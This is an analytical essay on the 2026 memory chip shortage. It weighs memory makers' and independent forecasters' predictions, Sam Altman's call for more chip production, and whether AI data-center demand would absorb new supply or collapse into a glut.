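Memory makers give the most pessimistic forecasts, and they stand to gain from them. Roach (2026) notes in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* that the company's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, gave this outlook on the day its shares began trading on Nasdaq. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung* that Samsung presented its forecast while moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts. A customer who expects shortages until 2028 is more likely to sign such a contract. Still, the makers know their order books and construction schedules better than anyone else.

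The independent forecasters expect the shortage to ease earlier than memory makers do. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, attributes the narrower gap in 2027 to expanding DRAM capacity and changing demand. Morales (2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the makers' own in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*.

TrendForce's forecast of stable prices is a little hard to reconcile with its expectation that HBM will more than double in price in 2027. If HBM becomes the more profitable product again, makers have a reason to move wafers back to it from ordinary memory. Lower PC prices seem more likely in 2028 than in 2027. Even if prices stabilize, a memory kit that has tripled in price would stay that expensive.

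### Altman's call for more production

TechRadar called Altman's solution to the memory crisis "unconvincing" in the headline of its report on his 4 November post. But his aim of increasing production is hard to fault, because it is the only remedy that lets both PC owners and data centers have more memory. His interest in it also predates the criticism. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip-making capacity.

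More production is a much weaker answer to people who want memory now. A factory approved in November 2026 would do little for PC prices before 2029 or 2030. Memory makers had already decided to build more, and prices gave them a stronger incentive than a post on X could. Promising plentiful memory later also doesn't settle who should have it in the meantime, which was the subject of the October remark.

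OpenAI could also take on some of the risk of expanding memory production, rather than only asking for more. A memory maker's great risk is that the customer will be gone by the time a new factory opens. A letter of intent leaves all of that risk with the maker, while a binding order or advance payment moves some of it to the buyer. Other customers were already doing this in March, when Joseph Moore, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by Kotaku, said they were "prepaying for large-volume deals". Samsung's multi-year contracts serve the same purpose. Altman's call would be more convincing if OpenAI had publicly committed to buying a fixed amount of memory from a new factory, at a price that covered the factory's cost.

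Altman could reasonably object that a firm commitment of that size would be reckless for a company that still loses money, but memory makers are cautious for the same reason.

### Whether AI would absorb the new supply

More factories would not necessarily leave more memory for PCs. Kim Ki-tae, who heads HBM sales at SK Hynix, told analysts in October that customers were asking for "more than twice the volume we can supply". If demand stayed at twice the current supply and output grew by 20% a year, makers would need nearly four years to catch up, which would take them to 2030, as Kwak predicted. But demand will grow, because cheaper memory would make AI cheaper to run and people would use more AI.

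However, customers may order more than they need. A buyer who expects to get half of an order has a reason to ask for double, and may ask several suppliers for the same chips. When supply improves, buyers drop the surplus orders within months. Car makers and electronics companies over-ordered in this way during the chip shortage of 2021, which contributed to the memory glut that followed.

There is better evidence that some of the AI demand is real. TechRadar reported that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it could not serve them all. Microsoft also said that demand exceeded its capacity. These companies were turning away or delaying customers who were ready to pay. But much of the money for new data centers comes from investors, whose enthusiasm can fade faster than people's use of chatbots.

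*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described how a rally in memory shares had already stalled in the summer as investors asked whether record spending on data centers would end in oversupply. Gartner forecast that servers would take 38% of DRAM in 2026. If a slowdown led their operators to buy a quarter less, it would free 3.8 exabytes, nearly as much as all of that year's new PCs contain.

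According to The Deep Dive, the Telegraph quoted an analyst who expected memory prices to ease if OpenAI scaled back and left its contracts unfulfilled. Kotaku expected other AI companies to buy the memory instead. Either could be right, depending on why OpenAI cuts back. If it runs short of money while its rivals are still growing, they will buy the memory, much as Microsoft moved in beside OpenAI at Abilene. If investors lose faith in AI companies generally, there may be nobody to buy it.

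Even then, PC buyers might have to wait to benefit, because customers with binding contracts would have to keep accepting memory they no longer needed. Some would probably resell it, but much of it would be server modules or HBM, which don't fit in a PC. Home users would therefore gain mainly as makers shifted uncommitted wafers back to ordinary memory. By that point, a half-idle PC would deprive data centers of very little memory, and the makers would be cutting investment again.
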